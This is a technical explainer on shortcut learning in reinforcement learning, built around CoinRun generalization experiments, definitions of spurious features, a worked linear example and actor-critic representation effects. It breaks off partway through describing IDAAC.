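# Spurious features and shortcut learning in reinforcement learning: the CoinRun case

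## CoinRun and the test on unseen levels

Shortcut learning in reinforcement learning is a failure to generalize. An agent trains on a limited set of situations and learns a rule that relies on some incidental detail, such as the background scenery, that happens to accompany success there. The agent then fails in new situations where the detail no longer accompanies success. The best-studied case is CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the game. A program generates as many levels as an experimenter wants, so it is easy to train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

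Overfitting means doing well on the training material and worse elsewhere. Shortcut learning is one of several causes of overfitting, and a CoinRun agent's scores alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (in a video game, the picture on the screen), takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps what the agent sees to probabilities of actions, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with distant ones counting for less:

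*R* = *r*₀ + *γ* *r*₁ + *γ*² *r*₂ + …

The discount factor *γ* is a number a little below 1. The value function estimates the return the agent can expect from the present moment on.

In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, so the value function is roughly the probability of reaching it, discounted for distance. If the coin is worth 1 and the agent reaches it after *T* steps, the return is *γ* to the power *T*; if the agent dies, the return is 0. Cobbe and colleagues set *γ* at 0.999, since a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. If the agent is certain to reach the coin, the value is 0.95 from 50 steps away and 0.61 from 500 steps away.

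Most CoinRun experiments train the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. It has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is the value function. The agent plays for a while, and the algorithm compares what followed each action with the critic's estimate. PPO makes an action more probable in similar observations if the outcome was better than the estimate, and less probable if it was worse. It also limits how far the policy can move in one update, because a big change based on a little play can ruin a policy that was working. The critic learns to predict the actual returns. The procedure doesn't specify which parts of the picture the network should use.

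### The game and its levels

The character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. In between are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom. Touching any of these kills the character at once. The level ends when the character dies, collects the coin, or reaches 1,000 steps. The only reward is a fixed positive one for collecting the coin, so there is no penalty for dying. An agent that runs into an enemy loses only the coin it might have reached, and it has to learn about enemies from that loss alone.

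The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel color image centered on the character. The image covers only part of the level, and the coin comes into view near the end. A still image does not show motion, but the agent needs to know its speed to time a jump, so Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the upper left corner whose shades give the horizontal and vertical velocity. They also tried giving the agent several recent frames, or a network with memory. Agents could learn with each of these methods, but they learned fastest with the painted squares, which the published CoinRun results use.

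A number called a seed determines each level. The generator first uses the seed to draw a difficulty from 1 to 3, each equally likely. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The generator also picks a visual theme at random. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists 34 backgrounds, 6 styles of ground, 5 appearances for the character and 9 for the moving obstacles. Backgrounds, grounds and characters alone give 1,020 combinations.

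The physics, rules, reward and direction of travel are the same in every level, and the coin is always at the right-hand end. Later experimenters broke that regularity by moving the coin. The theme changes a level's appearance but not how the character moves or what kills it.

### Training on some levels, testing on others

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents for each of two networks. Eight had fixed training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and each new episode used a level picked at random from the set. The ninth got a new seed each episode from about four billion, so it almost never saw the same level twice. All the agents trained for 256 million steps. The researchers repeated the experiment five times, with new training sets each time. They then measured performance on training levels and on levels the agent had never seen, without further training on the new ones, using 10,000 episodes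 per data point.

Both networks are convolutional, meaning they pass small filters over the image to pick out local patterns. Nature-CNN is a three-layer design from earlier work on Atari games, and IMPALA-CNN is deeper. The table gives the mean percentage of levels completed for six of the nine training conditions. The generalization gap is performance on the training levels minus that on unseen levels, in percentage points.

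| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | Gap | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
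| Unbounded | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solve nearly all of the levels they trained on but fail a third of the new ones. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that IMPALA-CNN does better on unseen levels for every size of training set, but at 100 levels the difference in their results is well within the spread between runs. IMPALA-CNN, the deeper network, first has an advantage at 500 levels, where it leads by almost ten points. The researchers then used the 500-level set to test training methods that might reduce overfitting.

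The gap between training and test scores also narrows for different reasons in the two networks. IMPALA-CNN's training score stays near 98% or above throughout, so nearly all of the narrowing comes from better performance on unseen levels. Nature-CNN, the smaller network, gets worse at its training levels as their number grows. Its training score falls from 99.45% to 89.24%, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing between 100 and 16,000 levels.

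How often did an agent repeat a level? In a plain-language summary, OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the company put the average episode at 100 steps and the number of levels the unrestricted agent met at roughly 2 million. If the other agents got through a similar number of episodes, an agent with 100 training levels played each of them some 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 played each about 125 times. (The same summary puts the repetitions at "thousands to millions", which is too high on those figures.)

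According to the paper, training and test levels come from the same distribution. However, in the notes to their released code, Cobbe and colleagues describe a test option that uses only high-difficulty levels. If they used that option for the published scores, some of the gap between training and test scores would reflect harder levels rather than overfitting. This is unlikely to matter much. Agents in the unbounded condition could not overfit to particular levels, so harder test levels should have lowered their test scores, but their training and test scores differ by less than a point for either network.

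### The later version in Procgen

Much of the later research uses a revised CoinRun from Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released in 2019 in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They judged this version "significantly more difficult" because it has no painted velocity squares. All 16 games use the same set of 15 actions, some of which do nothing in a given game, and the revised CoinRun has an easy and a hard mode. For tests of generalization, they recommended 500 training levels and 200 million steps in hard mode, or 200 levels and 25 million steps in easy mode.

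The scoring changed too. Procgen results are average returns, with a maximum of 10 in CoinRun, while the original results are percentages of levels completed. A return of 8 corresponds to collecting the coin 80% of the time, but comparing it with 80% in the table above does not show which agent generalizes better, because the observations, the difficulty settings and usually the amount of training differ.

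Even within Procgen, CoinRun refers to several tests. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the now-standard protocol of training on the first 200 levels in easy mode and testing on all later ones. *ARROW* (2026) creates separate tasks by changing the game's display settings, which can remove the backgrounds, restrict the themes, replace the artwork with generated or single-colored shapes, or stop the camera from staying centered on the character.

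Procgen provided a measure of how far an agent can get without skill, which the original experiment lacked. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with masked observations, and in CoinRun it still earned a return of about 5, which means it collected the coin in about half the levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that an agent pressing buttons at random earned a lower average return, 3.28, on unseen easy-mode levels. These figures don't apply directly to the original game, but if its baseline was similarly high, an agent that completes 67% of new levels has transferred much less than two thirds of its skill.

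A small gap can also be misleading, because agents that have learned little have little performance to lose on unseen levels. Keshari trained PPO agents for only 8 million steps on 200 easy levels, and their gap in CoinRun was 0.02 points out of 10, but their return on unseen levels was 5.72, not far above blind play. The return also depends on how an agent picks its actions at test time. When Keshari had the same networks always take their most probable action instead of sampling from the policy, the return on unseen levels fell to 3.57, which is hard to distinguish from random play.

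### What the gap leaves open

These scores do not identify the features an agent relies on, because a new CoinRun level differs from the training levels in layout, obstacle placement, and combination of background and sprites at once. An agent that fails on new levels might have recognized its training levels by their scenery and learned what to do in each. Or it might have learned to look at saws and ledges, but only in the arrangements it saw in training. Either agent would score well in training and badly on new levels.

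A gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels can arise even in a game with no scenery. In RandomMazes, another game from the 2019 experiments, the agent finds its way through a generated maze and sees only walls, empty cells, the goal and itself. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. This 24-point gap had not fully closed at 32,000 training mazes. The agents had a network with memory, so the comparison with CoinRun is imperfect, but the result still shows that a gap alone does not prove that an agent used the background.

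Most levels in the original test combined a familiar background with an unfamiliar layout. Assuming the generator picks each of the 34 backgrounds equally often, a given background appears in about three of every 100 training levels on average, and has only about a 5% chance of being absent from a set of that size.

In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) argue that Procgen's train-test gaps mix changes in appearance with changes in the composition of the scene, so a researcher cannot attribute the drop in performance to any one visual factor. They built a platform game in which the experimenter changes one aspect of the picture and keeps the physics and rewards fixed. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already partly separated these changes by modifying Procgen to have two tests, one with the training levels on unseen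 backgrounds and one with unseen levels on the training backgrounds.

Lee and colleagues trained PPO agents on a single level of the original CoinRun for 100 million steps, until the agents completed it every time, and then changed only the style of the background. Success fell from 100% to 34.6%, averaged over three runs. The layout and obstacles stayed the same, so the change in background must have caused the drop.

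That shows that a background can matter a great deal to an agent trained on one level, but we still don't know how much of the 33-point gap is due to backgrounds for an agent trained on 100 levels, which had to cope with many backgrounds during training. A new background could also hurt performance in more than one way. The agent may have used the old background as a signal for when to jump. Or it may have been responding to the ledges and saws all along, and the unfamiliar colors behind them made them harder for the network to detect.

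## What makes a feature spurious

An agent can fail on a new background because it relied on the background it saw in training, or because the unfamiliar colors disrupt its network's computations. Researchers describe these two faults with overlapping terms, some of which have no settled meaning.

### Four terms

A feature is any property of the observation that a network could compute, such as the color of the sky, the position of a particular cloud, or the presence of a saw two tiles ahead. A feature is spurious if it predicts reward or the right action on the training levels but not on new ones. It is irrelevant if it predicts nothing useful even on the training levels, as with random speckle that changes every frame. The presence of a saw is neither, because touching a saw kills the character on every level.

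A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well in training by using a spurious feature in place of the intended one. "Jump when the third cloud reaches the middle of the screen" is a shortcut if that cloud happens to be above a lava pit in training. A spurious feature does no harm if the agent's policy doesn't use it.

In the extreme case, the agent memorizes a level. It has in effect a stored list of actions for that level, and it uses the observation only to tell which level it is in and how far along it is. Both scenery and layout can identify a level, since an unusual arrangement of the first few ledges is as distinctive as the sky. Other shortcuts work across several levels. If most of the desert levels in a training set happened to open with a long jump, a rule of jumping early in desert levels would raise the average score without identifying any one level.

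An irrelevant feature can become spurious when there are few training levels. CoinRun's generator picks a level's theme without regard to its layout, so over all possible levels the theme carries no information about where the saws are. But in a set of 100 levels it carries a lot, because few levels share a theme. If the 1,020 combinations of background, ground and character are equally likely, a given level has about a 91% chance of being the only one of the 100 with its combination. In a set of 16,000 levels, about 16 share each combination, so the theme no longer identifies the level.

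### New compared with what?

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other. Machine learning researchers seldom use that definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12 defined the term causally. In 126 papers, a correlation was spurious because it did not generalize to unseen data, and in 104 because it had no relevance to the task. (Some papers gave more than one reason.)

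Defining every non-causal feature as spurious would be too strict for a game. Repainting the squares painted in the corner of the original CoinRun image would not change the character's speed. But the squares show that speed correctly on every level, so an agent benefits from using them.

A definition based on generalization has its own weakness because someone has to choose the new data. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely state which new conditions they mean, and point out that no correlation holds under all possible conditions. A feature of a CoinRun level is therefore spurious only relative to a particular set of test levels.

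Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classify decision rules by how they perform on two kinds of test data. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, it did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned the location. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes a test on new data from the same source but fails on data that differ systematically. A rule that fails even on new data from the same source uses what they call "overfitting features."

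Under that stricter usage, a CoinRun agent that relies on its training backgrounds and fails on new levels from the same generator has overfitted rather than taken a shortcut. Reinforcement learning researchers often use the word for both. The difference matters because an ordinary test on unseen levels exposes overfitting but misses shortcut learning.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field still has no unified formal definition. They propose one that compares two features for a given model. For example, the task might be to tell low digits from high ones, where each digit is red or green. When two images show digits of the same class in different colors, a model that relies on color wrongly gives different answers. When the digits have the same color but belong to different classes, it wrongly gives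 the same answer. The measure of shortcut bias combines these two kinds of error. It is 1 for a model that uses only color and 0 for a model that is always right.

Li and colleagues also prove that if a fully correct feature exists and a model is right some of the time but not always, then some feature qualifies as a shortcut relative to the correct one. Under this definition, we learn little from the fact that an imperfect model has a shortcut, so a researcher has to name the feature and measure how much the model relies on it. The definition also covers only two-class tasks, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a row.

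### A cloud, a timer and a wall

In a side-scrolling game, the scenery moves backward across the screen as the character moves forward, so a particular cloud marks a particular place in the level. On a training level, the cloud's position may predict a lava pit just ahead, but on a new level the same cloud appears above something else. Its position is therefore a spurious feature. The distance the cloud has moved since the previous frame, however, gives the character's speed on any level, and an agent that sees several frames can safely use it. Since the same object can carry both a spurious feature and a sound one, knowing that a network responds to the cloud is not enough to tell which feature it uses.

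A timer predicts the right action only if the game repeats itself. Suppose a level always starts the same way and has no random events. If the agent also acts the same way each time, it is always at the same spot at frame 212, so the rule "jump at frame 212" works. The rule fails on a new level, or on the same level from a different starting point.

But a timer could also carry valid information. CoinRun ends every episode after 1,000 steps, though it doesn't display a timer. If it did, an agent with 20 steps left and the coin far away could correctly predict, on any level, that it would earn nothing. The timer would then be a valid feature for estimating the value of the agent's situation, even though it would be spurious for deciding when to jump.

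Now suppose that a wall always stands beside the coin. New levels from the same generator also have the wall, so it still predicts reward and is not spurious by the ordinary test. An agent that heads for the wall and ignores the coin gets a perfect score on both training and test levels. The wall becomes spurious only when a designer builds levels with the coin away from the wall. Relying on the wall is a shortcut in the strict sense of Geirhos and colleagues, and more training levels of the same kind would not remove it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar ambiguity in the real game between the coin and the right-hand end of the level, where the coin is always placed.

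### A frame counter in Pong

In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) distinguish spurious features from irrelevant ones by their effect on a network. They call a feature irrelevant if it should not matter to the decision, such as the make of the other cars on the road for a self-driving car. Their example of a spurious feature is a landmark that a robot has memorized as its cue to turn, instead of using the obstacle it has to avoid. They built both kinds into the Atari game Pong, where the agent moves a paddle to hit a ball past an opponent.

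Their version of Pong had no randomness and restarted after the first point. They added a progress bar across the top that counted frames, and they put synthetic pictures, which they called distractions, beside the game. At each restart, the program picked one of two fixed ways to generate these pictures from the game's state.

The researchers trained four kinds of agent, which differed in how much of the screen they could see. They then tested each agent from new starting positions, and separately with new ways of generating the distractions. The table gives the regret, which is how far an agent's reward falls short of the best attainable, on a scale where the maximum is 1. For the two tests, regret is measured against agents trained under the test conditions.

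| What the agent sees | Training | New starting positions | New distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.001 | 0.655 | 0.699 |
| Everything except the counter | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.642 |
| Only the counter | 0.023 | 0.954 | 0.023 |
| Only the game itself | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

An agent that saw only the counter, not the ball, played nearly perfectly in training but failed almost completely from new starting positions. When only the distractions changed, its regret stayed at 0.023 because the counter remained reliable. Whether the counter is spurious therefore depends on what changes between training and testing.

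The first two rows are more informative because those agents could see the ball. From new starting positions, agents that saw both the full game and the counter had a regret of 0.655, compared with 0.001 for agents that saw the full game without the counter, so the counter caused the difference. When agents had both a valid cue and a spurious one, they came to depend on the spurious one.

To find where in the network this happened, Hüyük and colleagues divide it into a recognition part, which turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, and a decision part, which turns those numbers into an action. To divide the regret between the two, they keep the trained recognition part fixed and retrain only the decision part under the test conditions. The regret that this removes is decision regret, and the rest is recognition regret, because no decision rule can recover information that the recognition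 part has discarded.

For the agents that saw everything, 0.652 of the 0.655 loss was decision regret. Their networks still encoded what they needed to play from new positions, but the decision part had learned to use something else. So an agent can fail to act on an object that its network represents well. For the agents that saw only the counter, most of the loss (0.737 out of 0.954) was recognition regret.

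These results also complicate the researchers' account, which links irrelevant features to networks that keep too much information (measured as decision regret) and spurious features to networks that keep too little (measured as recognition regret). The agents that saw everything failed from new starting positions because of a spurious feature, yet nearly all of their loss was decision regret. The "irrelevant" distractions also don't fit the earlier definition of irrelevant. The program generated them from the state of the game, and they contained the same information as the game screen. They count as spurious because they predicted the right action in training and stopped doing so when the generating rule changed.

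A second experiment used a small maze with a locked door in one of three places. In training, the color of the key and door always matched the door's location. In the test, both were gray. Agents trained with the original colors had a regret of 0.911 in the test, while agents that also saw gray keys and doors in training had none. The researchers also gave the network less room to store information about the image, but this did not improve overall performance. Decision regret fell, but recognition regret rose because the network kept the color and lost the location.

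### Signal and scenery

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, devised a framework in which only the appearance of the levels differs. Behind every picture in a game is a state *s*, which consists of the true positions and speeds of everything in it. The agent does not see the state. It sees

observation = *h*( *f*(*s*), *g*_θ(*s*) )

where *θ* identifies the level. The function *f* produces the parts of the picture that work the same way in every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function *g*_θ produces the scenery, in a different way for each level, and *h* combines the two into one image. In a poster on the same work, Song and colleagues give the example of Sonic the Hedgehog, in which *f* draws Sonic, *g* draws the background and *h* renders the screen.

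The function *f* stays constant across levels, but its output changes as the character and the monsters move. The scenery also depends on the state, because it scrolls as the character advances, so an agent can use it as a substitute for the signal. Earlier experiments often used changing backgrounds that had little or no connection with progress, which could distract an agent but gave it less to exploit.

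Observational overfitting is the generalization gap that arises when the underlying game is the same in every level and the policy depends on *g*. A policy that ignores *g* earns the same reward on every level, so it has no gap. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar condition for robots, whose actions should depend on the object and not on the texture behind it.

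CoinRun fits this framework only partly, because its layouts change from level to level along with its scenery. Scenery in a platform game also cannot fully replace the signal, since a cloud can show how far the character has come but not where a pacing enemy is at that moment.

Evidence from Sonic, not CoinRun, led Song and colleagues to the framework. They trained agents on 47 Sonic levels, with a reward for moving to the right, and tested them on 11 unseen levels. Their saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive, highlighted the timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. This sensitivity does not prove that the agent needs those parts of the image.

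They then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, which contains the timer. It still reached a reward of 5,000, the level at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. This shows that the scoreboard is enough to master the training levels, but not that an agent that sees the whole screen uses it.

In a third experiment, the researchers tested that more directly by covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and measuring reward on the unseen levels. Mean reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA-CNN, the two networks from the CoinRun experiments. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains were two to three times that. This improvement in generalization is good evidence that the agents had relied on the scoreboard to some extent. But it was only about 10%, and test reward remained far below 5,000. Even allowing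 for differences between the two sets of levels, the timer was probably a minor cause of the failure.

### Why training does not remove the background

Song and colleagues next studied the linear-quadratic regulator, a problem simple enough to analyze exactly. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the cost is a quadratic function of both. The policy multiplies the observation by a matrix of weights. The observation had two parts, a signal that encoded the state the same way on every level and a much longer background that encoded the same state differently on each level.

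With one training level, the policy can get the state from either the signal or the background. It can put a weight of *α* on the signal and 1 − *α* on the background, and its action is the same for every *α*. All of these policies are optimal on that level, so the training objective does not distinguish between them. On a new level, the background encodes the state differently, and only the policy with *α* = 1 is still optimal.

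Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It does not find the policy with *α* = 1, for two reasons that Song and colleagues work out in a one-step version of the problem. In this version, the agent sees a random state, acts once and is penalized according to how far the result is from zero, so the best action exactly cancels the state.

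The agent learns to use the background partly because every update gives weight to it as well as to the signal, since both help reduce the error. If the weights start at zero, the weight on the signal reaches *m*/(*m* + 1) of its correct value after *m* training levels. On a new level, the agent therefore fails to cancel 1/(*m* + 1) of the state. The loss grows with the square of that fraction. After one training level, it is about a quarter of the loss from doing nothing, and after ten it is under 1%.

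The other reason is that networks start from random weights. Some combinations of weights have no effect on the output on any training level, so gradient descent never changes them, and they add noise to the output when a new background appears. This part of the error shrinks more slowly as training levels are added. With a state of 10 numbers and a background of 1,000, the researchers' formula implies that it falls by only a third when the number of training levels rises from one to ten. It almost vanishes at 100 levels, when the training backgrounds together cover every direction a new background could take.

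The researchers had to rely on experiments for the full problem, which has many steps. The gap grew roughly with the square root of the length of the background. Deeper and wider networks had smaller gaps.

### A worked example

In a simple hypothetical example, the right action is a number *x* that varies from moment to moment. The observation contains *x* itself, which is the true signal, and one background slot for each level. On a given level, that level's slot holds 3*x* and all the other slots hold zero. The policy multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results.

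The weight on the signal is *w*, and the weight on each training level's slot is *b*. On a training level the output is *wx* + 3*bx*, which is correct whenever *w* + 3*b* = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, including the intended one (*w* = 1, *b* = 0) and one that uses only the background (*w* = 0, *b* = 1/3).

Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and changes each in proportion to the error and to the size of the entry it multiplies. A slot's entry is three times as large as the signal, so on its own level its weight grows three times as fast. But the slot is active on only one of the *n* levels, while the signal is active on all of them. Averaged over the training set, each slot's weight grows 3/*n* times as fast as the signal's, so *b* = 3*w*/*n* throughout training. Substituting this into *w* + 3*b* = 1 gives

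*w* = *n*/(*n* + 9) and *b* = 3/(*n* + 9).

With one training level, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, and the output is 0.1*x* + 0.3 × 3*x* = *x*. The fit to the training data is perfect for any number of levels. A new level has a new slot, whose weight is still zero, so the output is only *wx*, where *w* is the weight on *x*.

| Training levels | Weight on signal | Weight on each slot | Output on training levels | Output on a new background |
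|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 100% of *x* | 10% of *x* |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 100% of *x* | 50% of *x* |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 100% of *x* | 92% of *x* |

The training score does not distinguish these three agents. Adding levels helps because the signal is the only entry that all levels share. Each additional level therefore strengthens the signal, while each slot gets support from only one level.

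The weight on the signal also depends on the strength of the background. If the slot holds *kx* instead of 3*x*, the weight is *n*/(*n* + *k*²). Song and colleagues proved the case *k* = 1. To get 90% of the right output on a new background, an agent needs 9 training levels if the background is as strong as the signal, 81 if it is three times as strong, and 900 if it is ten times as strong.

The starting weights also affect the result. If there is one training level and the signal's weight starts at 0.5 instead of zero, training ends with weights of 0.55 and 0.15. The output on the training level is again exactly *x*, but on a new background it is 55% of *x* instead of 10%.

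The problem can be worse in real games than in the example. A CoinRun test level, for instance, usually reuses a background from training with a different layout in front of it. Suppose a new level in the example reused the first level's slot but filled it with −3*x*. The agent trained on one level would then output 0.1*x* − 0.9*x* = −0.8*x*, which is nearly the full action in the wrong direction.

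### Ease of learning

In the example, the background gets more weight than it should partly because its numbers are larger, even though it predicts the right action no better than the signal does. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of effect in neural networks that classify inputs. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it.

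In one study, researchers trained networks on artificial data with two features. One feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The other was less predictive but easier to extract, because it had a larger scale in the input. The researchers compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier. When the less predictive feature was easy enough to extract, networks relied on it more than on the better one. This bias was clear, for example, when the less predictive feature was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the other. The bias was stronger in deeper networks.

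The same thing happened with pictures. In one test, each image contained a circle and a square whose colors indicated the class, and the researchers made the circle larger. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the circle even when the square was the better guide. In another test, networks learned to tell water birds from land birds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird, and they relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. When the researchers shrank the background relative to the bird, removed patches of it or took away its color, accuracy improved on birds in front of the wrong background.

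This makes it plausible that a CoinRun agent would rely on scenery, since the background fills much of the image and a saw takes up little of it. That is an inference, though, because these networks learned from labeled examples, not from reward.

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were nearly free of this bias, but the size of the background matters a great deal in the worked example, where the model is also linear. The results differ because their models had 3,200 training examples and 100 inputs, which was enough to determine the weights. The worked example always has one more weight than levels, so many solutions fit equally well, and which one gradient descent reaches depends on the scale of each input.

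Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, have since found another way linear networks can become biased. They analyzed data in which most examples share a shortcut feature, as when 95% of water birds appear in front of water. Networks learn the majority's feature faster, and it also has more influence on the output after training. By their formula, if two groups make up 95% and 5% of the data and the spread within each group is as large as its distance from the origin, the final weights are about 0.49 and 0.05. If the examples within each group are almost identical, the two weights are nearly equal. Methods that stop a network from becoming overconfident did not fully remove the imbalance.

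The order in which a network learns features can also matter. In Li and colleagues' experiments with colored digits, networks learned the color early in training, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. Random noise in the images increased the networks' reliance on color, even though the noise carried no information about the class. Smaller training batches reduced this reliance.

The clearest case in reinforcement learning involves two equally predictive cues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched the line's color, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time.

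*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) attributes this apparent general preference for color to agents learning to detect the goal through one of the image's color channels. The study trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the preference. Finding out which cue the training procedure favors therefore requires testing many agents, because a test on one shows only which cue that agent uses.

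## Why reward and repetition push agents toward background cues

A network trained on labeled pictures may learn to use the background because it helps predict the label. A reinforcement learning agent may do so for two more reasons. It has to estimate future reward, which can require details that are irrelevant to choosing the next action. It also generates its own training data, so its behavior affects which features occur together.

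### Same action, different value

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two levels of Ninja, another platform game in Procgen. Both levels open with the same arrangement of character, platform and bombs, and the best action in both is to move right, toward the goal. One level has a black background and takes a PPO agent 24 steps; the other has a blue background and takes 50. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening position has a value of 10 × 0.999²⁴ = 9.76 on the short level and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 9.51 on the long one.

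The screen shows only part of the level, and the visible platforms don't indicate how far away the goal is. The critic can estimate each level's value accurately only by recognizing the level, and the background color is enough for that. Raileanu and Fergus use the term "policy-value representation asymmetry" for the fact that an accurate value estimate requires more information about the level than a good policy does. On a new level, no agent could know the length from the first screen, but it could still move right.

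The difference of 0.25 in the Ninja example is small. Recognizing the level improves the critic's predictions more in CoinRun, where the starting value ranges across levels from 0.61 to 0.95 of the coin's reward even for a very good player. The value is also lower on levels where the agent often dies, so telling levels apart improves the predictions further.

Raileanu and Fergus plotted the critic's value estimate over the course of one Ninja level. For an agent trained on 200 levels, the estimate rose in nearly a straight line until the goal, as the true value does. This suggests that the critic had memorized how many steps remained. For an agent trained on 10,000 levels, the estimate did not rise in this way. It was less accurate (an error of 0.3 instead of 0.2), but the agent scored 8.8 on unseen levels, compared with 5.9 for the agent trained on 200.

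They also trained six PPO agents on 200 to 10,000 levels and found that value error and test score rose together. This is weaker evidence that accurate values harm the policy. Adding levels makes values harder to memorize, but it also improves the policy in other ways, so value error and test score would rise together even if neither affected the other.

### How the policy gets the critic's features

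In many PPO agents that play from images, the actor and the critic share a trunk of convolutional layers, which turns the picture into a list of numbers. One small output layer turns that list into action probabilities, and another turns it into a value estimate. Each update changes the trunk to reduce the combined error of both outputs. If levels with black backgrounds tend to be short, reducing the value error can train the trunk to compute a number that distinguishes black backgrounds from blue ones. The policy's output layer receives that number too. If jumping early happened to bring more reward on the black levels, the policy's own updates will give the number some weight.

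Value training makes the background easier for the policy to extract. The policy could still ignore this signal, but Hermann and colleagues found that image classifiers relied more on a feature when it was easier to extract. Much of the trunk's training also comes from the value error, because the policy's own updates are sparse and noisy. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same risk: if the value error dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy.

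In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) argue that one set of features generally cannot be ideal for both the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates value. In their example, an agent on an assembly line accepts or rejects each part. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, but the value depends on how many parts are left, which differs between levels. Features that captured only the value would not be enough to decide which parts to accept.

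They then measured, across the Procgen games, how much information a PPO agent's features carried about its current training level. When they gave the actor and the critic separate networks, the actor's features carried 20% less of this information than the shared features had, and the critic's carried 35% more. An agent with separate networks also outperformed a shared-network agent with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the improvement.

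Garcin and colleagues link this information to overfitting with a bound:

generalization gap ≤ √(2*D*²*I* / *n*)

*n* is the number of training levels, *I* is the information that the actor's features carry about the level, and *D* is twice the largest possible return. If the features carry no information about the level, the gap is zero. A 20% cut in *I* lowers the bound by only about 11%, and the actual gap may be far below the bound. The measurement includes information from anything that identifies a level, including its layout, so it does not show how much came from the background.

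### IDAAC: separating the two

Raileanu and Fergus proposed a remedy called Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic, or IDAAC. It has three parts.

The actor and the critic get separate networks, so the value error no longer changes the policy's features. Raileanu and Fergus thought this alone would not work, citing a 2020 experiment in which agents with fully separate networks made no progress on many games, apparently because the policy's noisy updates were not enough to learn useful features from images.

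To replace the lost training signal, the policy network also predicts the advantage, which is how much more return the agent can expect from an action than from following its current policy. The advantage depends much less on the level's length than the value does. In the Ninja example, wasting one step at the start lowers the expected return by about 0.01 on either level, even though the two levels' values differ by 0.25.

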